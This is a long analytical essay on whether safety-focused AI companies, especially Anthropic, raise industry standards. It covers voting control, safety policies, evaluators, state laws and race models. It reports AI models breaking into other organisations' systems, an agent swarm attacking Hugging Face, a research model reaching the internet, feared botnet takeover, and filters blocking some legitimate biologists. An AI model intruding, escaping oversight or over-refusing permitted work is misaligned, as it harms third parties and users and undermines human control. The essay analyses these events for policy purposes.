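Even if nobody lost control of AI, a race could leave a handful of people with enormous power. Amodei has admitted that this could include people at his own company. In his January essay he wrote that it was "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to say so, but that AI companies were a risk second only to authoritarian governments. AI companies control large data centres, train the best models, know most about how to use them, and in some cases could influence hundreds of millions of users.

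The cost of compute helps concentrate this power. Only a few companies can afford frontier training, and they can use the revenue from their models to buy more compute. New competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept Google from monopolizing the field, but they needed so much capital that they became closely tied to a few giant companies, including Google.

Inside most of these companies, a few people also have the final vote.

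| Company | Who has the final vote |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Its founders, with 50.1% of votes on ordinary matters |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation, which appoints and can remove the company's directors |
| Google | Page and Brin, who hold just over half the votes in its parent company through shares with ten votes each |
| xAI | Musk, who had about 79% of the votes in SpaceX, according to a filing made before it bought xAI |

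Anthropic's arrangement can be defended on safety grounds. Now that the company has sold shares to the public, investors might try to replace directors who delay a profitable model, and founders with a majority of votes can stop them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is another check on the founders, because it can appoint most of the board.

However, a voting majority protects the founders' judgement, whether or not that judgement is good for the mission. It would stop shareholders from punishing Anthropic for recklessness as well as for caution. Page and Brin had their majority when Google hurried to announce Bard, and Musk controlled xAI when it released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests. OpenAI, where no founder has a majority, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. These few decisions can't establish a pattern, but they give no reason to think that founders' control makes a company careful. Extra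 votes also wouldn't have saved the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in 2023, since it already had full legal control.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and thinks Amodei's essay is a reason to stop entrusting him with so much power. Amodei partly agrees. He writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, wants outside evaluators inside every frontier company, and says some forms of coordination will need government support. Until governments provide it, Anthropic's pace depends largely on a small group of people who can change their minds, as the company's leaders did in February about their promise to pause.

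## Whether safety-minded companies raise standards across the industry

Anthropic probably won't build most of the world's powerful AI, so much of the good its founders hoped to do depends on what OpenAI, Google and others copy from it. The break-even condition includes this influence as *s*, the amount by which a company's example makes its rivals safer. If *s* is small, Anthropic's defenders have to base their case on the company's own carefulness and its chance of being first.

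### How good practice spreads

Amodei describes several ways a race to the top can work. Companies can adopt safety techniques that a rival has published. Good practices attract staff, so other employers have a reason to match them, and customers and journalists sometimes add to the pressure. Anthropic also lobbies for laws that would bind the whole industry.

Techniques do spread between AI companies. In October 2023 Anthropic's researchers used a sparse autoencoder to separate the activity inside a small language model into pieces that people could often recognise as concepts. In May 2024 they did the same with a version of Claude 3. OpenAI published similar work on GPT-4 a month later, and Google DeepMind released a large set of sparse autoencoders in July. But outside researchers had posted much the same idea a few weeks before Anthropic's first paper, using small models that anyone could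 download. The method would have spread without Anthropic, though it might have taken longer for anyone to show that it worked on a commercial model.

The claim about staff is harder to check. Amodei says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. He doesn't name a practice that spread this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want.

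Safety-minded companies can also lower standards elsewhere by hiring safety researchers from other companies. Jan Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, the same month he resigned from OpenAI's Superalignment team. He might have left anyway, but a safety researcher has more reason to stay and argue for higher standards if there is no safety-minded company to join.

Customers also push safety standards both up and down. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are strict enough to block some legitimate biologists, and Amodei complains that competitors advertise their models as more permissive.

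### Written safety policies

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, drawing on ideas from the evaluators who later became METR. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Meta published a framework in February 2025, and xAI published a draft.

The order fits a race to the top, but governments were also pressing companies to publish. Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks by February 2025. Meta and xAI both did so that month, and the deadline explains their timing better than Anthropic's example does. Anthropic probably contributed mainly by giving governments a working policy to point to when deciding what to ask for.

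*Anthropic has solved alignment*, an apparently ironic LessWrong post, argues that competitors never adopted similar commitments, so Anthropic's promise to pause put only Anthropic at a disadvantage. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, whose 2023 framework barred it from releasing a model that still posed a high risk after safeguards. But as these policies spread, so did exceptions that apply when rivals are careless.

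Safeguards against biological weapons are a better example of a company raising standards, because they changed what customers could get from a model. Anthropic switched on its stricter protections in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced comparable ones for a new product in July. OpenAI's framework already required them at that level of capability, so it would probably have added them without Anthropic's example. Anthropic did show that a company could run such filters and keep growing, though if competitors now sell models with looser filters, the practice has spread more widely than Anthropic's level of strictness.

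### Reports and outside evaluators

Companies were reporting on their models' dangers before Anthropic took the lead. OpenAI published a long account of GPT-4's risks in March 2023, four months before Anthropic published its first comparable document. Anthropic has since gone further, with reports that assess the risk from its models as a whole. In September 2026 it also proposed that companies disclose how much AI speeds up their own research. Google DeepMind published figures on this in October. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its own evidence in mid-November, about two weeks after METR's findings on Anthropic. Publishing nothing has apparently become embarrassing, which gives some support to Amodei's theory. But there is no sign that any of these companies changed its plans because of the figures it published.

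Embarrassment also pushed companies to disclose without Anthropic's example. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI admitted on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, followed by Anthropic on 30 July and Meta on 5 August. Google disclosed three cases from May only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. OpenAI went first, but it had little chance of keeping the intrusion quiet because Hugging Face had already detected it.

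The offer to give outside evaluators employee-like access is the best recent evidence for the race to the top. Amodei committed Anthropic to it on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI matched the offer within a day. No law or deadline required either company to act. But both were under pressure, because the summer's attacks were recent and Coxon had resigned from Anthropic four days earlier. OpenAI might therefore have made a similar offer that autumn anyway.

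An offer also takes little effort to make. Two months later, Mowshowitz's *AI #195* described OpenAI's new evaluators as "somewhat embedded". METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic were a stronger check, since METR publicly contradicted the company about how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, and evaluators who find something alarming can't stop a release.

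A government could give them that power. Hashim and colleagues report that in November California released proposals that included independent monitors in AI laboratories and emergency shutdowns. If the proposals become law, a practice that Anthropic adopted voluntarily in September will have helped make a much stronger requirement look reasonable, which is how Amodei says the race to the top works.

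### The companies' record on state laws

California's SB 53 turned some voluntary practices into legal duties. Its predecessor, SB 1047, would have required safety plans for the largest models and let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of those changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

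Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks after Anthropic endorsed it. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies comply by meeting European or federal standards instead. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version when supporting regulation was politically dangerous. Legislators had drafted the bill before Anthropic endorsed it and might have passed it anyway. But the endorsement made it harder for Newsom, who had vetoed the previous bill, to say that the industry couldn't accept this one.

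The law binds every large developer, which no voluntary policy can do, but it requires little. Companies write their own frameworks, and the fine for a violation is at most $1 million, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic was the first company to write a separate "frontier compliance framework", which was weaker than its main policy and contained nothing binding about models it uses only internally. Amodei defends this as necessary flexibility. If rivals copy it, Anthropic's example will have helped them comply with the law while promising less.

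Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of trying to weaken bills in California and New York. Anthropic's requests on California's SB 1047 partly support this, as does co-founder Jack Clark's public comment in 2025 that New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, was too broad. Neither shows that Anthropic wanted no law, and it was more helpful on California's SB 53 than its main rivals were.

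Anthropic's draft federal bill did more damage to its reputation. When the text leaked in October 2026, safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The bill would also have overridden significant parts of state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people normally circulate what they are asking for, so the draft suggested Anthropic was content with too little.

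In this case critics raised Anthropic's standards. The company said it would revise the bill, and by 30 November Amodei was writing that a federal law should mainly set a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and shouldn't weaken companies' liability for harm.

### What an independent scorecard shows

The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety. The first three rounds of grades provide a rough test of whether rivals have been catching up with Anthropic.

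| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |

OpenAI and Google improved more than Anthropic, as we would expect if they were copying it. However, the institute changed its criteria between editions, and a company can raise its grade by publishing documents. In a race to the top, the least careful competitor most needs to improve, but xAI has barely done so.

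The grades are also much worse on the danger that matters most here, losing control of AI at least as capable as people. No company's plans for preventing this scored above a D in either 2025 edition, so Anthropic's rivals have had little to copy from it in this area.

### The exchange between Calvin and Amodei

After the draft bill leaked, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, asked what kind of company Anthropic really was and listed nine items. Four concerned its speed: a team designing its own chips, compute deals worth $500 billion, Claude leading 26% of the company's AI development work, and massive spending on faster research. The other five were the weaker scaling policy, the separate compliance framework, the letter to Congress playing down Claude's hacking, the draft bill, and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

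Amodei answered at length in October. As Mowshowitz summarises it, he called the first four ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown, and defended the two policy documents. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the remaining three better. He then gave a list of his own:

- supporting SB 53 and other state laws;
- running strict filters on biology;
- delaying the general release of Mythos from February to June;
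- arguing in June that governments should be able to block the release of a model;
- refusing the Pentagon's demands in February;
- supporting export controls, against the wishes of business partners;
- declining to sell to companies under Chinese control;
- publishing detailed reports on risk;
- contributing 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Most of these lost Anthropic money or political goodwill, so they are good evidence that it will make sacrifices, though Mowshowitz adds that in several cases other considerations had left it little choice. The list is much weaker evidence about *s*, because a sacrifice makes the industry safer by example only if another company copies it. Rivals didn't follow Anthropic on a third of the list. By Amodei's own account, they use Anthropic's biology filters as a selling point against it, and no other frontier company he knows of restricts sales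 to Chinese-controlled firms. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls.

Other companies have been quicker to follow Anthropic's products than its safety policies. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also run a "race to the top" on safety, and that this encourages others to do both. He considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think promoting them justifies encouraging the race to superintelligence, particularly since Amodei admits that a company can still set an example from second place. That admission is hard to reconcile with the remark on Calvin's list. The timing of Google's responses supports Mowshowitz's view. Google took less than ten weeks to answer ChatGPT with Bard, but eight months to follow Anthropic's first safety policy with its own.

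A careful company may also make the whole industry look more respectable. The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried, but argues that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI" (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Google and Meta would probably have built AI without Anthropic's example. That example could plausibly make a government less likely to ban the technology, though nobody has measured this effect.

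### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The three-sentence statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It says Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, although the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and urges people to oppose what its signatories see as a reckless grab for power that the company justifies as benefiting everyone.

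The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants to stop the race, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed AI up. Geoffrey Irving, who had once urged DeepMind in a memo to scale up its language models, also signed. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports about 430 signatories by the next evening. The organisers counted more than 1,000 by 24 November.

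Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, attributes this breadth partly to vagueness. People who think Anthropic is moving too fast and people who think it wants to regulate its competitors out of business can both object to self-serving regulation. The list therefore shows widespread distrust of Anthropic, but not agreement on what it should do instead.

Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, gives the organisers' more specific reasons: that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as an advantage, that it "quietly" dropped its promise to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. Anthropic's own documents support the first two charges. Its filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps build the next. The word "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic announced that it was dropping the promise and explained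 why. Its lobbying record only partly supports the third charge.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that the signatories agreed on little except how dangerous a company becomes when it "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) reports that he also argued a company can't convincingly call itself safe while weakening earlier commitments. It also points out that the letter is not a technical test of Anthropic's models. Hendrycks has himself advised xAI, and another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded it. Those ties don't make their argument wrong, but xAI has a worse safety record and nobody organised a statement about it. The signatories say they singled out Anthropic because only Anthropic uses safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions.

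Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the statement directly. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that the company did not immediately respond when asked. The next day, Amodei told CNBC that the pull between safety and progress was one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company", and compared Anthropic's policy to driving at 90 miles an hour in a car that could do 200. WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports that at the Nasdaq he promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Taken literally, this promise goes further than the company's written policy, which does not promise to delay when a close rival has weak safeguards.

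In September Anthropic answered Coxon's criticism by saying it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Both could be right, since the company with the strongest safeguards may still not be safe. The Future of Life Institute's panel ranked Anthropic first with a C+, and the institute's founder, Max Tegmark, signed the statement.

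### When a few careful developers can change the rest

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) centres on imitation between developers, which the race models discussed earlier leave out. It simulates up to about 1,000 developers linked in a network. Each developer either always takes safety precautions or never does, and races separately against each of its neighbours. Skipping precautions makes a developer faster but may cause a disaster that wipes out its gains. From time to time, a developer compares its total earnings with a neighbour's and is more likely to copy the neighbour's strategy if the neighbour earns more.

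Suppose unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones but have a 50% chance of disaster. With the researchers' values for a short race, two safe developers earn about 51 units each per round, and two unsafe ones about 38. When an unsafe developer races a safe one, the unsafe one earns about 76 and the safe one about 2. Everyone would do better if all were safe, but each developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. When all developers have the same number of links, unsafe development takes over.

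The result changes if a few developers, called hubs, have far more links than the rest. A hub adds up its earnings from many races, so it looks very successful and its neighbours copy it. When the researchers fixed the best-connected developers as permanently safe, unsafe development fell sharply across the network. In a very long race, one such developer in 1,000, placed at the largest hub, was usually enough to convert everyone. (It did so even when the risk was low enough that society would have preferred faster development.)

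This is a mathematical version of the race to the top, but it needs conditions that frontier AI mostly doesn't meet. The effect depends on some developers having far more links than others, and it mostly disappears when everyone has similar numbers of links or when the researchers divide each developer's earnings by its number of links. Only a handful of companies compete at the frontier, and nearly all of them compete with one another, so they have similar numbers of links. Anthropic could be a hub for the thousands of smaller firms that build on its models, but those firms aren't the ones likely to lose control of a superintelligence.

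The safe developers in the model also never change their minds, whereas after two and a half years Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise to pause. In a short race, giving safe developers extra money or speed did not make up for having too few of them. This weakens the case for trying to improve the industry by funding one careful company to keep up with the leaders.

### How much the example is worth

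Rivals have copied reports, tests and some safeguards, mostly against misuse, and Anthropic deserves part of the credit. To get a value for *s*, suppose again that the risk is 30% if a rival builds powerful AI first. Suppose also that the copied practices address a third of that risk and eliminate a third of the part they address, and that half of the copying happened because of Anthropic. Then *s* is about 1.7 points. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, its example can offset about 1.1 points of risk from speed. The 2023 critic's estimate of its acceleration was between 1.5 and 2.5 points, which is more than the example alone would offset. If Anthropic is also 5 points safer than its rivals, the amount it can offset rises to 2.8 points, slightly above the critic's range.

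These numbers are invented, and the result depends most on the share of the risk that the copied practices address. If those practices worked equally well against loss of control, *s* would be 5 points, and Anthropic's example alone would offset 3.3 points. There is little evidence for that yet, so a realistic value for *s* today is probably a point or two. That is enough to matter if Anthropic's main effect was to bring powerful AI forward by a few months, but it is far less than the 22 points that a third competitor adds in Gan's scenario.

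## Whether a racing company can slow down

If Anthropic's example makes its rivals only slightly safer, the case for racing depends mostly on how Anthropic would behave late in the race. Defenders of safety-motivated companies usually expect them to slow down when their models become dangerous and use the time to make those models safe. A company that never slows down might still win the race, but the world would gain little from its winning.

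### Spending a lead on safety

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user CA23 (2026) infers a three-stage plan from Anthropic's behaviour. Anthropic would race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use up its lead on alignment research. Finally, it would attempt a pivotal act, a decisive step that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. Anthropic hasn't announced such a plan, but part of it is in the company's current scaling policy, which promises a delay if safeguards are inadequate, but only while Anthropic is clearly ahead or its close rivals are well protected.

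The pause can last only as long as the lead, and CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. In another online discussion, someone guessed with very low confidence that a well-run one-year pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from about 40% to 20%. If the risk fell by the same proportion each month, a three-month pause would leave it at about 34% and a one-month pause at about 38%.

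CA23's estimate may be too low. Amodei has said that Anthropic led by several months in early 2026 and gave up much of that lead by holding back Mythos. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before suggests that the lead could grow again. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was winning customers by September, and Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

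A lead also gets shorter when everyone speeds up. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its rivals, and they start improving twice as fast. They will then reach its present position in six weeks. If AI automates AI research, the leader will have the least time to slow down when it most needs to.

The leader can't see its rivals' unreleased models, so it has to guess how long it can safely wait. After signing a White House accord in September, Anthropic said, according to thezvi, that "you can't do safety from second place". If Anthropic believes this, it is unlikely to assume it can wait long, since it would have to resume development well before its lead ran out.

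CA23 argues in the plan's favour that it is one of very few that anyone has fully laid out, and that commercial success gives Anthropic political influence. The plan might even be the best strategy if the risk of misaligned AI is negligible, but Anthropic would then have little reason to pause.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

A company that is behind could instead drop out, which would remove a competitor and give the leader more time. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to do this for a safety-conscious project with compatible values that would probably build AGI within about two years, with details to be worked out case by case.

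OpenAI has never acted on this promise, and nothing it did in 2026 suggests that the promise still guides its plans. Some forecasters would say that the condition for acting on it is close to being met. The AI Futures Project wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. But OpenAI can reply that no other project is about to build such AI first, and it decides for itself which rivals have compatible values. If it stopped competing, it would also still owe most of its computing bills.

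The promise was always likely to fail in a close race, because several companies can each believe they will be first. It would work best if one project were far ahead, but that project would then be under less pressure anyway.

### What one company's restraint achieves

Gan uses his race model to work out what happens if one of three companies slows down alone. Before the slowdown, each puts 50% of its compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. His equations also imply the slower company's chance of winning the commercial prize, which starts at one in three.

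| Slower company's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three slow equally | Slower company's chance of the prize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

In the bottom row, the company almost stops its capability research and lowers the risk by 18 points, about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three companies. Most of the reduction comes from the company's own AI becoming safer. If the rivals hadn't slowed at all, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%, so their slowing accounts for only about 4 points.

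At least in this model, a company that stops alone does make a difference, but it gives up nearly all its chance of the prize, and the world is still more likely than not to suffer a catastrophe.

A small act of restraint can even make rivals speed up. When one company slows, each of the others becomes more likely to win. They then have less to gain by hurrying, but more of their value depends on the prize. Gan finds that they slow only if the prize is a large enough share of everything at stake. Under his condition, that share must exceed half with three companies, two-thirds with four and three-quarters with five, so each new frontier company makes it harder for restraint to spread.

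In November 2026 two writers on AI argued about whether companies should stop anyway. Scott Alexander opposed a strategy he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, and that without one the world will need careful people inside the leading companies. Mowshowitz replied in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that people who quit and raise the alarm obviously have an effect.

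Gan's figures partly support Mowshowitz, since restraint by one company lowers the risk. However, Gan treats the company that stops as no safer than the others. If the most careful company is the one that stops, the risk falls by less than the table implies.

### When rivals would slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and ask why two companies that would both rather stop might not.

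In their model, each company develops its technology until it decides to stop for good. Progress raises a company's profits and lowers its rival's, but it also risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. Past a certain point, each company would rather stop if the other does too. For example, if another month of development would raise a company's profits by 2% but carry a 3% chance of disaster, it should stop as long as its rival will.

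If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither will race past the point where the first one stops. The first to stop knows that its rival will notice and then want to stop too, so they don't need a law or treaty. If the rival finds out late, the first to stop loses too much ground before the rival responds, so both may keep racing until disaster. Finding out sooner prevents this, but it also tempts each company to wait until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped.

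Fudenberg and Koh also model companies that suspect their rival will never stop. The companies always race to disaster when trust is low, but when it is moderate they may instead stop immediately, depending on what each expects the other to do. Somewhat better monitoring can then make the outcome worse, because waiting for proof becomes more attractive than stopping first.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can change speed whenever they like. Safety improves at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the most capable AI gets ahead of safety. The companies can therefore avoid all danger by pacing, which here means advancing together at the speed of safety. Let *g* be that speed as a fraction of full racing speed. Let *α* measure how much a company's own progress raises its profits, *β* how much its rival's progress lowers them, and *λ* how dangerous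 racing is.

| Danger from racing | What the two companies can sustain |
| --- | --- |
| *λ* below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only |
| *λ* between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α* | Racing or pacing |
| *λ* above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not racing whatever happens |

In one of the paper's examples, *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, which puts the two cut-offs at 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, each company gets 0.40 if both pace forever and about 0.34 if both race forever. A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets even less, so each needs a reason to expect that the other will slow down in response.

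Secrecy can undermine the agreement. Suppose companies can hide a new model until they release it, and danger stays at 0.9 whenever AI is ahead of safety. A company that secretly breaks the agreement then gets about 0.34 if its rival notices immediately, but 0.42 if its rival never does. A company therefore gains by cheating if the secret lasts long enough. Pacing can survive any delay in detection only when the danger of racing is above the upper cut-off.

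Both models have only two companies, and each cares about a disaster only because it would end its profits. The companies would therefore keep racing longer than the public would want. Leaders who also care whether people survive should find it easier to agree to slow down.

The companies now leading the race can't see each other's progress nearly this well. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models about two months before it announced them, which is a long time when leads last a few months. Embedded evaluators could shorten that delay, but only if they can tell rivals or a regulator how far a company has progressed. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November findings suggest that companies will resist such disclosure.

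### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work at least three times in 2026. Altman said that July's attack on Hugging Face had forced it to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Then a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

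OpenAI described the last of these pauses in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI used the pauses to fix what had gone wrong.

No rival seems to have paused in response. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's last pause. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Anthropic, OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. OpenAI could keep launching products during the pause because it had already trained them, so it gave up much less by stopping. If its rivals didn't know about the pause at the time, they had no chance to match it.

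Anthropic's latest delay is different because, according to Amodei, no accident caused it. On 30 November he announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. This appears to be the delay of more than a month that Anthropic disclosed to investors in October. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others.

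Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see training begin. It accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But if Fudenberg and Koh are right, rivals have little reason to slow down in response to a delay they can't check. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

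All these pauses lasted, or are due to last, days or weeks. They show that a frontier company can pause briefly without losing its place. None has yet tested whether a company would stay paused while a rival passed it.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

Before September, Anthropic's offer to slow down depended on its rivals. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, quotes the company as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Employees of several companies wrote in an open letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools. More than 1,300 computer scientists eventually signed the letter.

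Amodei turned the idea into three steps. First, every frontier company would admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have since offered to do. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law hindered them. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

He gave two reasons for acting now. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in the July attack a swarm of AI agents had worked together with fanatical devotion. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the whole internet.

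The evaluators wouldn't slow anyone down, but they could verify a slowdown if one happened.

In November Amodei added a short waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt, although it can also make models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait.

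Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days at each generation would add 12 weeks. Amodei's proposed law would add 12 to 18 months over the same six generations, close to the extra year or two that he says could greatly reduce the risk.

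The law would probably achieve less than that, because companies could keep using their previous models for capability research during each wait. Still, Anthropic wants a wait of at least 60 days if every company has to observe it, compared with the 14 days it will wait on its own.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company agreed to set up internal controls on its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team to check that the controls work. Each also agreed to use an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the results. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards.

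Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It includes no penalties, doesn't require companies to publish their audits and sets no limit on how fast they develop AI.

Gan applies his model to the accord and finds that it wouldn't slow the race, because each company would gain as much as before from going faster. Better audits could still reduce the danger. If they made safety research 25% more productive and the companies didn't speed up, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies would respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, so the chance would fall only to 66%.

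The accord could still be a useful foundation. A government that wanted to limit the speed of AI development would need auditors inside every major company, and six companies have now agreed in principle to have them. The six include most of the frontier developers, among them xAI, which has the weakest safety record of those discussed here.

### A limit on how capable AI may become

A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and Brockman proposed a different approach, in which companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

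Pachocki suggested measuring progress by perplexity, another way of expressing the loss in the scaling laws. A model with a perplexity of eight is as unsure of the next word as if it had to choose among eight equally likely ones, so better models have lower perplexity. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI had already published its own figures and asked other companies to do the same.

Jared Kaplan, who helped discover the scaling laws, replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. For instance, a company could keep its score poor by not training on the kind of text used in the test. He also warned that the limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a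 model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text.

His last objection is particularly strong, because some of the year's worst behaviour seems to have involved that kind of training. OpenAI had trained the main model in the Hugging Face attack to be unusually persistent, and in August it paused reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity alone would not have restricted that work.

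However, the exchange did lead two rivals to publish comparable figures on their models within weeks of each other. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that this sort of openness makes mutual restraint easier.

### Antitrust law and Congress

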